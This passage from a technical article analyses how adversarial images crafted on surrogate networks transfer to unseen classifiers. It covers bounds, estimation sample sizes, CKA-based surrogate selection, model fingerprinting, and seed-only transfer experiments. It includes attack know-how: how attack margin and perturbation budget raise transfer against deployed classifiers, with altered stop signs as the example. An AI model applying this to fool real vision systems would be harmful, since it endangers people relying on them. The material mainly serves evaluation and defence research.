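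This is reasonable evidence that using more surrogates helps, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from their number. The researchers added the fully connected networks first and the convolutional ones afterwards, so the later surrogates were also more like the ResNet-18. Testing on one unseen model per set of images cannot measure population risk, which is an average over many networks.

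### The bound in numbers

The main theorem limits the transferability error in terms of the number of surrogates. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of surrogates,

TE ≤ 4R + √[ (18γβ²/N) × ln( 2^(2+1/γ) × H^(1/α) / δ ) ].

Here β is the largest possible loss, α is a number greater than 1 that the user chooses, and γ = α/(α − 1). H measures how strongly the surrogates depend on one another and equals 1 if they are independent.

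R is a version of Rademacher complexity, a standard measure in learning theory. Each surrogate is given a random plus or minus sign, and R measures how well, on average, an input chosen to fit those signs can cause a high loss on the plus networks and a low loss on the minus networks. R is 0 if every network labels every input correctly. If the loss runs from 0 to 1 and, for every pattern of signs, some input causes a loss of 1 on the plus networks and 0 on the minus networks, R is 0.5. The first term of the bound is then 2, although the transferability error can never be more than 1.

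Yao and colleagues leave the theorem in symbols, but it is easy to put numbers into the second term. Take a loss of at most 1, independent surrogates, γ = 2 and δ = 0.05, which corresponds to 95% confidence. With 100 surrogates, the second term is

√[ (36/100) × ln(4√2/0.05) ] ≈ 1.3.

With 18 surrogates, the most used in the experiments, the term is about 3.1, which gives no information because the error cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 17,000 surrogates, which one machine would need 186 years to train at four days per network. For independent surrogates, a value of γ close to 1 makes the term smaller, but it is still 0.96 with 100 surrogates, and reaching 0.1 requires about 9,100. These figures leave out the first term.

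The first term may be even worse. For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues prove an upper limit on R that multiplies together the weight norms of every layer (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and divides by √N. Suppose a network has three layers, each with a weight norm of 10, and the input also has a norm of 10. For 100 surrogates, the limit is about 3,000, although R cannot exceed 0.5.

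The theorem is more useful as a guide to what might help attacks transfer. The researchers use it to recommend more surrogates, less dependence between them and, where an attack overfits, simpler surrogates. Their experiments only partly support the advice about simplicity. When they capped the size of the surrogates' weights, the attacked networks' average accuracy was 92% with the tightest cap, 78% with a cap ten times looser and 80% with the loosest. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so the simplest surrogates produced the weakest attacks. On ImageNet, retraining three surrogates in a way that made their weights smaller raised the average success rate of each of three attack methods by 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points on the five tested architectures that weren't among the surrogates.

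Their case for treating surrogates as dependent is less convincing. They argue that networks trained for similar tasks tend to get the same easy examples right and the same hard ones wrong, but this agreement doesn't show dependence. Two throws of a heavily weighted coin also usually agree, though neither affects the other. Networks trained with the same recipe and separate random seeds are independent in the same way, so H = 1 is the right value for that population. Dependence matters if the surrogates share something that the unseen model may not, such as their training images.

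### One fixed input or every possible input

Estimating the transfer probability of one picture takes far fewer networks, provided that the picture was chosen without looking at the networks used for the estimate. Each network is then an independent trial that either succeeds or fails. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, states that with probability at least 1 − δ the share of N networks fooled is within

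√[ ln(2/δ) / (2N) ]

of the true transfer probability. With 100 networks and 95% confidence, that is ±0.14.

| Number of networks | Second term of the bound by Yao and colleagues | Margin for one fixed picture |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3.1 | ±0.32 |
| 100 | 1.3 | ±0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | ±0.04 |
| 17,000 | 0.10 | ±0.01 |

The margin column applies to one picture's estimated probability, while the bound column limits how far an attacker's picture falls short of the best one. The attacker chooses that picture by looking at the surrogates and could end up with any permitted picture, so the proof needs a guarantee that covers all of them at once. Some of the difference between the columns also comes from the proof, which applies a similar inequality several times and loses a little precision each time.

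Suppose, for example, that an attacker has 1,000 altered pictures, each of which would fool exactly half of the population, and tests them all on ten networks. Each picture has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fooling all ten, so on average about one will do so. If the attacker picks that one, it will seem to transfer every time, but its transfer probability is still 50%.

The margin grows with the number of pictures it must cover at once. For 100 networks, it rises from ±0.14 for one picture to ±0.23 for 1,000. Covering every permitted version of a 224-pixel photograph this way, with a margin of ±0.1, would take about 26 million networks. This method is wasteful because it counts nearly identical pictures separately, even though most networks give them the same label. Rademacher complexity avoids this by measuring how many different patterns of success and failure the pictures can produce.

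An attacker can still optimise a picture and get a fair estimate of how often it transfers by crafting it on one group of networks and testing it on another. Katzir and Elovici crafted inputs on one network and tested them on 100 others, so the margin of ±0.14 applies to each input individually. Such a test cannot show whether another picture within the same budget would transfer more often.

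## How does training a set of networks give an estimate, and how many are needed?

We can estimate how often an altered picture transfers by training a sample of networks and counting how many it fools, much like an opinion poll. Three networks give almost no idea of this rate. A hundred are enough for a rough estimate, but measuring rare successes, such as an unseen model giving one chosen wrong label, can take many hundreds.

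### The procedure

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, wrote that they knew of no way to evaluate transfer except to train a representative set of networks and test the input on them. For the altered stop sign, this takes five steps:

1. State the population: which architectures, training images and settings it includes, and how likely each one is.
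2. Train a sample of networks from it, each with its own random seed.
3. Set some of the networks aside as surrogates and craft the altered pictures on them.
4. Show every altered picture to the other networks, the test networks, and record a 1 if the picture fools the network and a 0 if it doesn't.
5. Average the results.

The fourth step produces a table with a row for each picture and a column for each test network. Each row's average estimates that picture's transfer probability. Each column's average is the transfer rate to that network, and the average of the whole table estimates the transfer rate across the population. Katzir and Elovici followed this procedure with one surrogate and 100 test networks.

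Levy and colleagues call the row average the approximate expected transferability. With n test networks f₁ to fₙ, it is

S(x′) = (1/n) Σ 1{fⱼ(x′) ≠ y}.

The targeted version counts fⱼ(x′) = t instead.

### Counting errors or averaging confidence

A small sample makes this score coarse. With three test networks, it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Levy and colleagues give the example of an attacker with ten test networks who wants the best 100 of a large set of altered pictures. If 1,000 of the pictures fool all ten networks, they all score 1, so the attacker has to pick 100 of them at random, even though some would fool far more of the population than others.

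Their solution is to replace each yes-or-no result with the network's confidence in the true label. A classifier converts its scores into confidences with a function called softmax, which makes them all positive and makes them add up to 1. If cⱼ(x′) is network j's confidence in the true label, the new score, which they call the heuristical expected transferability, is

H(x′) = (1/n) Σ (1 − cⱼ(x′)).

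Suppose pictures A and B both fool all three test networks. The networks' confidence that picture A shows a stop sign is 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, while for picture B it is 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. Both pictures have a count score of 1, but the confidence score is 0.60 for A and 0.97 for B. Picture B is probably more likely to fool a fourth network, because A only just fooled the first three. Levy and colleagues compared the two scores using three networks and found that the confidence score was better at identifying the pictures that transferred.

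The confidence score is not a probability, and it can put two pictures in the wrong order. Suppose every network gives picture C a confidence of 0.45 for "stop" and 0.55 for "yield", so C fools them all. Every network gives picture D 0.40 for "stop" and 0.15 for each of four other labels, so D fools none of them. Yet D scores 0.60 and C scores only 0.55. The confidence score helps choose between pictures when there are few networks, but anyone reporting how often a picture transfers still has to count the networks it fools.

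### How many test networks?

For one fixed picture, the number of networks fooled follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. The precision of the estimate can therefore be calculated without running an experiment.

| Test networks fooled | Estimate | 95% confidence range for the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% to 63% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 26% |
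| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3% |
| 2 of 100 | 2% | 0.6% to 7% |
| 15 of 750 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.3% |

The upper limits in the first three rows come from a short calculation. If a picture's true transfer probability is p, the chance that it fools none of n networks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 63% for three networks and 3% for a hundred. The last two rows use the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small proportions.

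To estimate a probability p to within a margin m, a researcher needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

networks. Measuring a probability of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750. At four days per network, one machine would need more than eight years to train that many ResNet-50s. Measuring a probability of 30% to within ten points takes only about 80.

For 100 networks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±0.14. This is wider than most of these ranges because it holds for any probability, including 50%, where counts vary most. Counts vary much less when the probability is near zero, but the margin also has to be much smaller to be useful. An operator could not judge whether targeted transfer is a real threat from an estimate of 2% with a margin of 14 percentage points.

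Comparing two training methods takes even more networks. Suppose an operator hopes that a new training method will halve the probability that a network will read a particular altered stop sign as "yield", from 4% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the operator would have to train about 1,100 networks with each method.

### Why more pictures cannot replace more networks

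Testing another picture takes almost no computation compared with training another network, so a researcher with three test networks might try 100,000 pictures and report 300,000 results. The extra pictures don't improve the estimate of any one picture's transfer probability, which is still based on three networks. They do improve the estimate of the average transfer rate across the population, but only up to a point.

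Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses tables of this kind, in which every result belongs to both a row and a column. His model splits each result into four parts:

result = overall average + picture effect + network effect + remainder.

The picture effect is how easily a picture transfers in general, and the network effect is how easily a network is fooled in general. The remainder covers anything specific to the combination, such as one network's particular weakness to one picture. If the table is complete, with R pictures and C networks, the variance of its average is

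σ²(pictures)/R + σ²(networks)/C + σ²(remainder)/(R × C).

Adding pictures shrinks the first and last terms but has no effect on the middle one, which only more networks can reduce.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the average transfer rate is 30%. A single yes-or-no result then has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose 0.05 of this comes from differences between pictures, 0.01 from differences between networks and 0.15 from everything else.

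| Pictures | Networks | Standard deviation of the measured rate | Same, if every result were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 5.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 100,000 | 3 | 5.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.2 points | 0.1 points |

Testing a hundred times as many pictures on three networks barely improves the estimate. The last column is calculated as if every result were an independent observation, which makes the rate look far more precise than it is. Owen found an extreme case in Netflix's table of more than 100 million film ratings, where this mistake would understate the films' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 56,000.

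Other fields of machine learning use the same approach. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, separates the effects of training seeds, game maps and their interaction. It adds a term for evaluation noise, because the same agent can get different results on the same map. A transfer study doesn't need that term, because an ordinary image classifier always gives the same picture the same label.

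Owen's method draws rows and columns from the table at random, with replacement, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. The spread of these averages shows how uncertain the original average was. It tends to be slightly too wide, which is safer than being too narrow. The method still needs a reasonable number of networks, because three networks can form only ten different samples of three.

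The size of the network effect depends on the measurement, and it can be very large. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, varying only the seed and stopping each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no change within the budget alters the network's label. The program had up to five minutes for each of 100 digits. At a budget of 0.007, it succeeded for 54.3% of the digits on average, with a standard deviation between networks of 28.9 percentage points. The standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.057 points.

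Le and Cao also split the 100 digits into two halves and compared each network's results on them. The correlation between the halves was at least 96.6% at every budget they tried, so the differences came from the networks, not from the choice of digits, and using more digits would not have reduced them. If transfer rates varied this much between networks, the average over three networks would have a standard deviation of about 17 points, however many pictures were used.

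The study's other dataset, images of the surface of Mars that the networks sorted by whether they showed frost, gave a different result. The standard deviation between seeds was 5 to 6 points at most of the budgets and 11.8 points at the largest budget. Random variation over 100 images would by itself produce 4 to 5 points, and the correlation between the halves fell as low as 31.1%. The size of the network effect is therefore hard to guess in advance. Certified robustness also differs from resistance to transfer, because the program may fail to find a proof even when no adversarial input exists. The study therefore gives a good reason to measure how much transfer rates vary between seeds, but does not show the size of that variation.

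*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models. The usual error bar for its 1,000-question benchmark was ±3.4 points, which accounts only for the choice of questions. Variation between training runs was about twice as large.

More networks cannot replace more photographs either. Suppose a researcher compares two attacks on the same 100 photographs. If the photographs are unusually easy to attack, both attacks benefit and the effect mostly cancels out. But if they happen to suit one attack better, the comparison will favour that attack however many networks the researcher trains. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) shows this for comparisons of two methods on a shared test set. The researcher can detect the problem only by testing on new photographs.

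### What makes a sample representative?

All these calculations assume that the test networks are independent random draws from the stated population. This is easy to arrange if the networks in the population differ only in their seeds.

Researchers often save time by fine-tuning, which means further training a network that somebody else has already trained. Levy and colleagues did this for their road-sign and X-ray experiments. A hundred networks fine-tuned from one set of weights probably vary less than a hundred trained from scratch, because Kwok and colleagues found that random differences matter most early in training. Results from the fine-tuned networks would apply to an operator who starts from the same weights, but not necessarily to anyone else.

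When the set includes several architectures, the number of architectures also limits the precision of the estimate. Training five architectures with 20 seeds each gives 100 networks. But if the population is supposed to cover all the architectures a company might use, the variance of the estimated rate includes the variance between architectures divided by 5, not by 100. More seeds would not reduce that part.

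Transfer rates can differ widely between architectures. Lukas and colleagues crafted inputs using a small residual network and tested them on independently trained networks of five designs. A VGG19 network gave the same wrong label as the original network for 34% of the inputs, and a MobileNetV2 network for 61%. They report one figure per design, so some of the gap may come from the random seeds. Publishing a separate rate for each architecture is still safer than publishing a single average, and it lets readers weight the rates by how common they think each architecture is.

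The training images also affect how often inputs transfer. Lukas and colleagues' inputs produced the matching label less often in independent networks trained on CINIC than in those trained on CIFAR-10, like the original network. CINIC adds shrunken ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10. If all the test networks share the surrogate's training images, the measured rate may be too high for a network trained on different images.

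### Choosing surrogates by similarity

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* proposes choosing surrogate networks deliberately instead of at random. It is written for a company testing one particular network before release, so the target is fixed and the uncertainty is about which surrogate an attacker will use. The paper recommends crafting attacks on some surrogates that are very similar to the company's network and some that are very different, in the hope of covering a wider range of weaknesses.

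It measures similarity by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. CKA compares which pictures two networks treat as alike. A researcher shows both networks the same pictures and records the output of every neuron in one layer of each. Let X be the first network's table of outputs, with a row for each picture and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the second network's. After subtracting the average from each column,

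CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. Reordering the neurons or multiplying all their outputs by the same number does not change it, and the two layers can have different numbers of neurons.

Suppose two layers have one neuron each and are given pictures of a stop sign, a yield sign and a tree. The first neuron outputs 1, 1 and −2, so it groups the two signs. The second outputs 2, −1 and −1, so it groups the yield sign with the tree. If X is the first neuron's outputs and Y is the second's, YᵀX is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, and XᵀX and YᵀY are both 6, so the CKA is 3²/(6 × 6) = 0.25.

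*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* suggests using at least one surrogate with a CKA of about 0.55 or more and at least one with about 0.35 or less, and preferably five or more surrogates in total. It would then estimate the risk by regression. The paper contains no experiment of its own. Its thresholds and evidence come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared 20 convolutional networks.

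That evidence is weak. Klause and Bunzel found CKA scores between 0.32 and 0.57, with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the suggested thresholds are two standard deviations from the average. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, only about four of the 190 pairs of networks lie above the upper threshold and about four below the lower one. Most of the 20 networks would then have no surrogate that counts as similar.

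No attack in the study showed a consistent correlation between CKA and transfer across the networks. Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree, a simple prediction program, to predict transfer rates from the similarity score and each network's number of layers. For targeted attacks, 96% of its predictions for black-box methods and 91% for the Carlini & Wagner method were within one percentage point of the actual rate. But for white-box attacks as a group, it did worse than always guessing the average rate.

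The successes may also have little to do with similarity. The number of layers is enough to identify many of the networks, and the researchers split the results at random, so networks in the test data had usually appeared in the training data too. The tree could have learned each network's typical rate without using CKA. The rates are also unusual. PGD transferred 75% of the time when targeted and 46% when untargeted, although causing a chosen label is normally much harder than causing any error. Klause and Bunzel may have counted success differently from most researchers.

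CKA scores also depend on the number of pictures. The standard formula compares each picture with itself as well as with the others, which raises the score. Two unrelated layers of 1,000 neurons that output random numbers would have a CKA of about 0.91 on 100 pictures and about 0.09 on 10,000, so a threshold of 0.55 means little without the number of pictures. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased. They recommend a related distance measure for small samples because its square has an unbiased estimator.

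This method would not estimate transfer probability even with a perfect similarity measure, because surrogates picked for being extreme are not a random sample of those an attacker might use. Their average success rate therefore does not describe any population. The method makes more sense as a stress test for serious weaknesses. Five surrogates are also very few. Even if they were drawn at random and none of their attacks worked, attacks from up to 45% of surrogates could still succeed.

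### Picking winners

Choosing the best pictures and measuring their success on the same networks overstates that success, as with the earlier picture that fooled ten networks by luck. Such luck is common with only three networks. Of 1,000 altered pictures that each have a true transfer probability of 30%, about 27 will fool all three (0.3³ = 2.7%).

Selection does help when the pictures have different transfer probabilities. If 900 of them have a transfer probability of 10% and the other 100 have one of 80%, about 52 will fool all three networks, and nearly all of those will come from the better group. Their average transfer probability is about 79%, which is above the 17% average for the full set but below the 100% measured on the three networks. The solution is to use three separate groups of networks: one to craft the pictures, one to choose between them and one to measure how often the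 chosen pictures transfer.

Lukas and colleagues ran into this problem while developing a way to detect stolen networks. A company that sells access to a classifier may worry that a customer will use its answers to train a copy. The researchers looked for adversarial inputs that give the original and its copies the same wrong label but do not have this effect on networks trained independently. They call such inputs "conferrable" and score them by

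conferrability = (share of copies giving the label) × (1 − share of independent networks giving it).

Lukas and colleagues trained 18 copies on labels produced by the original network and 18 independent networks on the true labels, all with the CIFAR-10 photographs. They then optimised inputs against all 36 networks and kept those that scored at least 0.95. The scores were almost perfect on these 36 networks, but at the smallest budget they averaged 0.49 on five new copies and five new independent networks. The new copies gave the expected label 85% of the time and the new independent networks 42% of the time. They concluded that training more networks might help.

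The inputs were still useful as a fingerprint, because the owner can test them on a suspected copy and count how often it gives the expected labels. At a budget of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, Lukas and colleagues treated a network as a copy if it matched at least 75% of the time. In a test on ten unseen networks, every copy matched more often than every independent network. A thief could defeat the method by training the copy to resist adversarial inputs, which reduced the match rate to 15%.

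The threshold has to be high because independent networks also matched more than half the time at this budget, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten labels. Lukas and colleagues attribute this partly to pairs of similar classes, such as cats and dogs, which networks often confuse anyway. False accusations are therefore a risk, and testing so few networks cannot rule them out. Even if an owner tested ten independent networks without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%.

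## How much transfer survives when only the random seed changes?

If an attacker knows a classifier's architecture, training images and settings but not its weights, the best surrogate is a network trained the same way from a different random seed. In published tests of networks that differ only in seed, the share of the surrogate's adversarial inputs that also fool the other network ranges from about 1% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from how far the attack pushes each input past the surrogate's decision boundary.

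### One surrogate and a hundred retrained networks

Katzir and Elovici measured the effect of the seed one input at a time. In their first experiment, the surrogate was a convolutional network trained on the MNIST digits. They picked 1,000 test digits at random, made 100 altered versions of each, and tested every version on 100 networks that differed from the surrogate only in their starting weights. Their second experiment used 101 copies of VGG-19, a larger convolutional design, with one copy as the surrogate. For this experiment, they made 100 altered versions of each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs.

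They made the inputs with an attack called HopSkipJump. It needs two images, the original and a real image from the class that the attacker wants the surrogate to report. The attack then works in rounds:

1. Search along the straight line between the two images for the point where the surrogate's label changes.
2. Work out which way the decision boundary faces at that point.
3. Take a small step perpendicular to the boundary, and use the result in place of the second image.
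4. Repeat until the change is suitable or the attack reaches its maximum number of rounds.

The standard version works out the boundary's direction by sending the network many queries. Katzir and Elovici knew the surrogate's weights, so they calculated the direction from them, which was faster.

| | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Mean untargeted transfer probability | 0.08 | 0.36 |
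| Mean targeted transfer probability | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation across all altered inputs | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Average standard deviation among versions of one image | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Every input fooled the surrogate, so changing the seed cut the success rate from 100% to 8% on digits and 36% on photographs. Transfer probability varied widely between images. Most digits had a low or negligible probability, while a very few averaged 0.8 or more across their altered versions. For targeted attacks, no digit averaged more than 0.6.

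Katzir and Elovici count a targeted success when the second network repeats the surrogate's wrong label, so dividing the targeted mean by the untargeted mean gives the share of transferred errors that repeat the surrogate's mistake. That share is about 25% on digits and 64% on CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 11% by chance. The digit figure could be anywhere from 18% to 33% because the targeted mean, 0.02, is rounded. The photograph figure is more precise.

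HopSkipJump starts from an image of a chosen class, so the surrogate probably mislabeled most of the adversarial images as that class. But Katzir and Elovici do not explain how they picked the class, so easily confused pairs such as cats and dogs may account for part of the 64%.

### The photograph matters more than the alteration

Katzir and Elovici concluded that transfer is "local", meaning that it depends heavily on which image the attacker starts from. Their standard deviations show how heavily. The variance among versions of one image, as a share of the total variance, is roughly

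- MNIST: 0.02² / 0.18² ≈ 1%;
- CIFAR-10: 0.19² / 0.45² ≈ 18%.

The remaining 99% and 82% come from differences between images. Both percentages are upper limits, because the published figure is an average of standard deviations, and squaring an average gives a smaller number than averaging the squares. Suppose a tenth of the digits had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the rest had none. The average would still be 0.02, but differences between altered versions of the same digit would account for 12% of the variance instead of 1%, which is still far less than the share from differences between images.

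This may be partly because the 100 versions of each digit were very similar. HopSkipJump looks for the closest point at which the surrogate's label changes, so several runs on one digit could end in almost the same place. A different attack might have produced more varied changes and a wider range of transfer probabilities for each digit.

The large differences between images also make the CIFAR-10 average of 36% less precise than 10,000 inputs would suggest. Those inputs came from only 100 photographs. Owen's formula for tables of this kind gives a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points from the choice of photographs alone, compared with about ±0.9 points if the inputs were independent. For the digits, which came from 1,000 originals, the margin is about ±1 point.

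### Nearly all the networks or nearly none

On CIFAR-10, most altered photographs fooled either nearly all of the 100 networks or nearly none. Their success rates have a published standard deviation of 0.45, close to the maximum for a mean of 0.36, which is √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.48 and occurs when every rate is 0 or 1. The 0.45 must describe the untargeted results, because a mean of 0.23 allows a standard deviation of at most 0.42.

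The same numbers set a minimum for how many inputs transferred very well. If p is an input's transfer probability, the average of p(1 − p) over all the inputs is

0.36 − 0.36² − 0.45² ≈ 0.028.

For any input with a p of 0.8 or less, p(1 − p) is at least 0.2p, so these inputs contribute at most 0.028/0.2 = 0.14 to the mean of 0.36. Inputs with p above 0.8 must contribute at least the remaining 0.22. Since p cannot exceed 1, they make up at least 22% of all inputs. Rounding in the published figures could lower this to about 20%.

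This fits poorly with Katzir and Elovici's statement that perfect transfer on CIFAR-10 is "extremely rare". Inputs that fooled all 100 networks may well have been rare, but unless the 0.45 is a mistake, about 2,000 or more of the 10,000 inputs each fooled over 80 networks. That is a serious risk for anyone running such a network, even if an attacker cannot tell in advance which inputs those are.

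The researchers also draw too much from the spread within single photographs. Altered versions of some photographs had very different transfer probabilities, and the researchers took this to mean that the versions fooled different sets of networks. But if one version fools 30 networks and another fools 60, the 30 may all be among the 60, in which case some networks are just easier to fool than others. The published averages don't include how often two versions fool the same network, which would settle the question.

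### Changing the surrogate's seed

In the first two experiments, a single surrogate produced all the inputs. The third tested whether another surrogate would have given the same results. Katzir and Elovici trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, used two as surrogates and kept 100 for testing. They drew 100 photographs at random and made 100 altered versions of each photograph on each surrogate, using the same attack settings for both inputs in a pair. They measured how often the two inputs in a pair had the same result.

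| | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all inputs | 82% | 80% |
| Agreement, leaving out inputs that fooled no network | 14% | 27% |

The first row looks high mainly because both inputs often failed. Katzir and Elovici therefore preferred the second row and concluded that transfer depends strongly on the surrogate's random weights. But the second row is too low, because it leaves out many cases where the surrogates agreed and keeps every case where they disagreed.

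A fairer measure compares the agreement with what chance would produce. Suppose that each comparison involves one matching pair of inputs and one test network, and that the second row leaves out the comparisons in which both inputs failed. In the untargeted test, the two inputs had different results in 20% of comparisons. For the second row to be 27%, both must have succeeded in 7.4% of comparisons and both failed in 72.6%. If the two surrogates were equally good, each had a success rate of 7.4% + 10% = 17.4%. Two unrelated sets of inputs with that success rate would agree 71.3% of the time, so the agreement corrected for chance is

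(0.80 − 0.713) / (1 − 0.713) ≈ 0.30,

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The same calculation for the targeted test gives 0.14. Chance also puts the second row in perspective. Unrelated inputs would score about 10% on the untargeted measure and 6% on the targeted one, so the published 27% and 14% are both more than twice what chance would produce.

These corrected figures are only rough, because the third experiment is hard to reconcile with the second. The calculation implies average transfer rates of 17% untargeted and 12% targeted, about half the 36% and 23% that the researchers had measured with the same architecture. A new draw of 100 photographs is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Even if the researchers counted a pair as agreeing only when both inputs had the same result on every test network, at most 27% of pairs could have included an input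 that fooled any network, which is too few for an average rate of 36%.

On either reading, retraining the surrogate changed which inputs transferred. The success of an input made with one surrogate only weakly predicted whether its counterpart made with the other would transfer.

### Inputs that stop at the boundary

The main weakness of all three experiments is the choice of attack. Katzir and Elovici note that HopSkipJump produces inputs "very close" to the surrogate's decision boundary. These inputs, like those with the smallest changes that Szegedy and colleagues tested, can fail to fool another network if its boundary is slightly different.

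The attack's search makes transfer even less likely. HopSkipJump looks for a direction in which the surrogate's boundary is especially close to the original image, and most other networks' boundaries will probably be farther away in that direction. In a direction chosen without looking at either network, the second network's boundary should be closer than the surrogate's about half the time. If the surrogate's boundary is 1 unit from the image and another network's is 1.2 units away, moving the image 1 unit fools only the surrogate, while moving it 1.3 units fools both.

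In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed in their seed and compared attacks that stop at the boundary with attacks that go well past it. They counted only photographs that both networks labelled correctly before the attack. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

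| Attack | Where it stops | Average size of change | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, margin 0 | just past the boundary | 0.18 | 3.9% |
| DeepFool | just past the boundary | 0.41 | 5.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, margin 30 | well past the boundary | 0.99 | 82.9% |
| PGD, 40 steps | at a budget of 8/255 per pixel value | 1.41 | 89.9% |

The two Carlini–Wagner rows use the same attack and differ only in the margin by which the wrong label's score must beat every other score for the attack to succeed. Raising this margin from 0 to 30 increased the transfer rate from 3.9% to 82.9%, although the networks still differed only in their seed.

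The attack's designers, Carlini and Wagner (2016), had already seen this effect in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training images, crafted inputs on one network with margins from 0 to 40, and tested them on the other. The transfer rate rose steadily up to a margin of about 20, where it levelled off near 100%. These networks differed in their training images as well as their seeds, which should have made transfer harder. To improve transfer, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, crafted inputs that the surrogate misclassifies with the greatest possible confidence, instead of inputs with the smallest possible change.

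Researchers disagree about how far past the boundary an input has to go. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distances between the boundaries of different kinds of classifier, using handwritten digits and a set of Android apps. For most pairs, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the original input was to the nearest boundary. They concluded that a change only slightly larger than the minimum is enough for transfer. But their measurements also allow for a gap almost as large as the minimum change, which would require an attacker to nearly double the change. In the ResNet-18 test, the Carlini–Wagner changes that transferred well were more than five times as large as those that stopped at the boundary. Ravikumar and colleagues published no results for margins in between, so a smaller increase might have worked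 nearly as well.

Katzir and Elovici's averages of 8% and 36% therefore come from inputs that barely fool the surrogate. A capable attacker with the same knowledge would use some of the remaining perturbation budget to push the inputs farther, so these averages are a poor estimate of what such an attacker could achieve.

Katzir and Elovici's CIFAR-10 average is high for an attack that stops at the boundary. The rates in the ResNet-18 test were 4% to 6%, and the highest such rate that Ravikumar and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, for the older VGG-11 design, was 16%. Katzir and Elovici's average may be high because some of their changes were large. They do not state a perturbation budget, and HopSkipJump begins with points on the line between two real photographs. If it stopped early, an altered picture of a cat could still be partly a picture of a truck. Almost every network might then label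 it "truck", which would also help explain the high label agreement and the many inputs that fooled nearly all the networks. The sizes of the changes would show whether this happened.

### Attacks that use the whole budget

Attacks that use the full perturbation limit can transfer almost perfectly on CIFAR-10. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested pairs of residual networks that differed in their random starting weights, which they expected to be the worst case for transfer. Seven steps of PGD on one network, with a limit of 8/255, reduced the other's accuracy from 92.7% to 6.6%. For a version with layers ten times wider, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 0.0%. A direct attack on a wide network left it with 4.1% accuracy, so the transferred attack was at least as effective as one that used the network's own weights.

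Using a surrogate did make attacks less effective against networks that had been trained on adversarial inputs to make them more resistant.

| Resistant network | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Under an attack from a retrained copy | Under a direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary width | 79.4% | 57.7% | 47.1% |
| Ten times wider | 87.3% | 64.2% | 50.0% |

The transferred attack lowered each network's accuracy by a little over 20 percentage points, which is between 60% and 70% of the drop caused by the direct attack. Adversarial training therefore helped mostly by making the networks harder to fool in general. Keeping the seed secret also gave them some protection, which it had not done for the ordinary networks.

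How much transfer survives a change of seed depends on the rest of the training recipe that the two networks share, so no single number can describe it. Ravikumar and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with three architectures and two optimisers (methods for adjusting the weights during training). In each test, the surrogate and the unseen model had the same architecture and optimiser and differed only in their seed. With Adam as the optimiser, the transfer rate was 98% for ResNet-18 but only 49% for a version of VGG-11.

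For a given recipe, the transfer rate hardly depended on the seeds. In the PGD tests on CIFAR-10, its standard deviation between runs was 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points, much less than the 28.9 points that Le and Cao found for certified robustness. A few pairs of networks may therefore be enough to estimate the average rate for one such recipe, but they would not be enough to estimate the probability that a single input transfers. Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that initialisation does not affect transfer, which is reasonable for the average rate, but Katzir and Elovici's third experiment suggests that a new seed can still change which inputs transfer.

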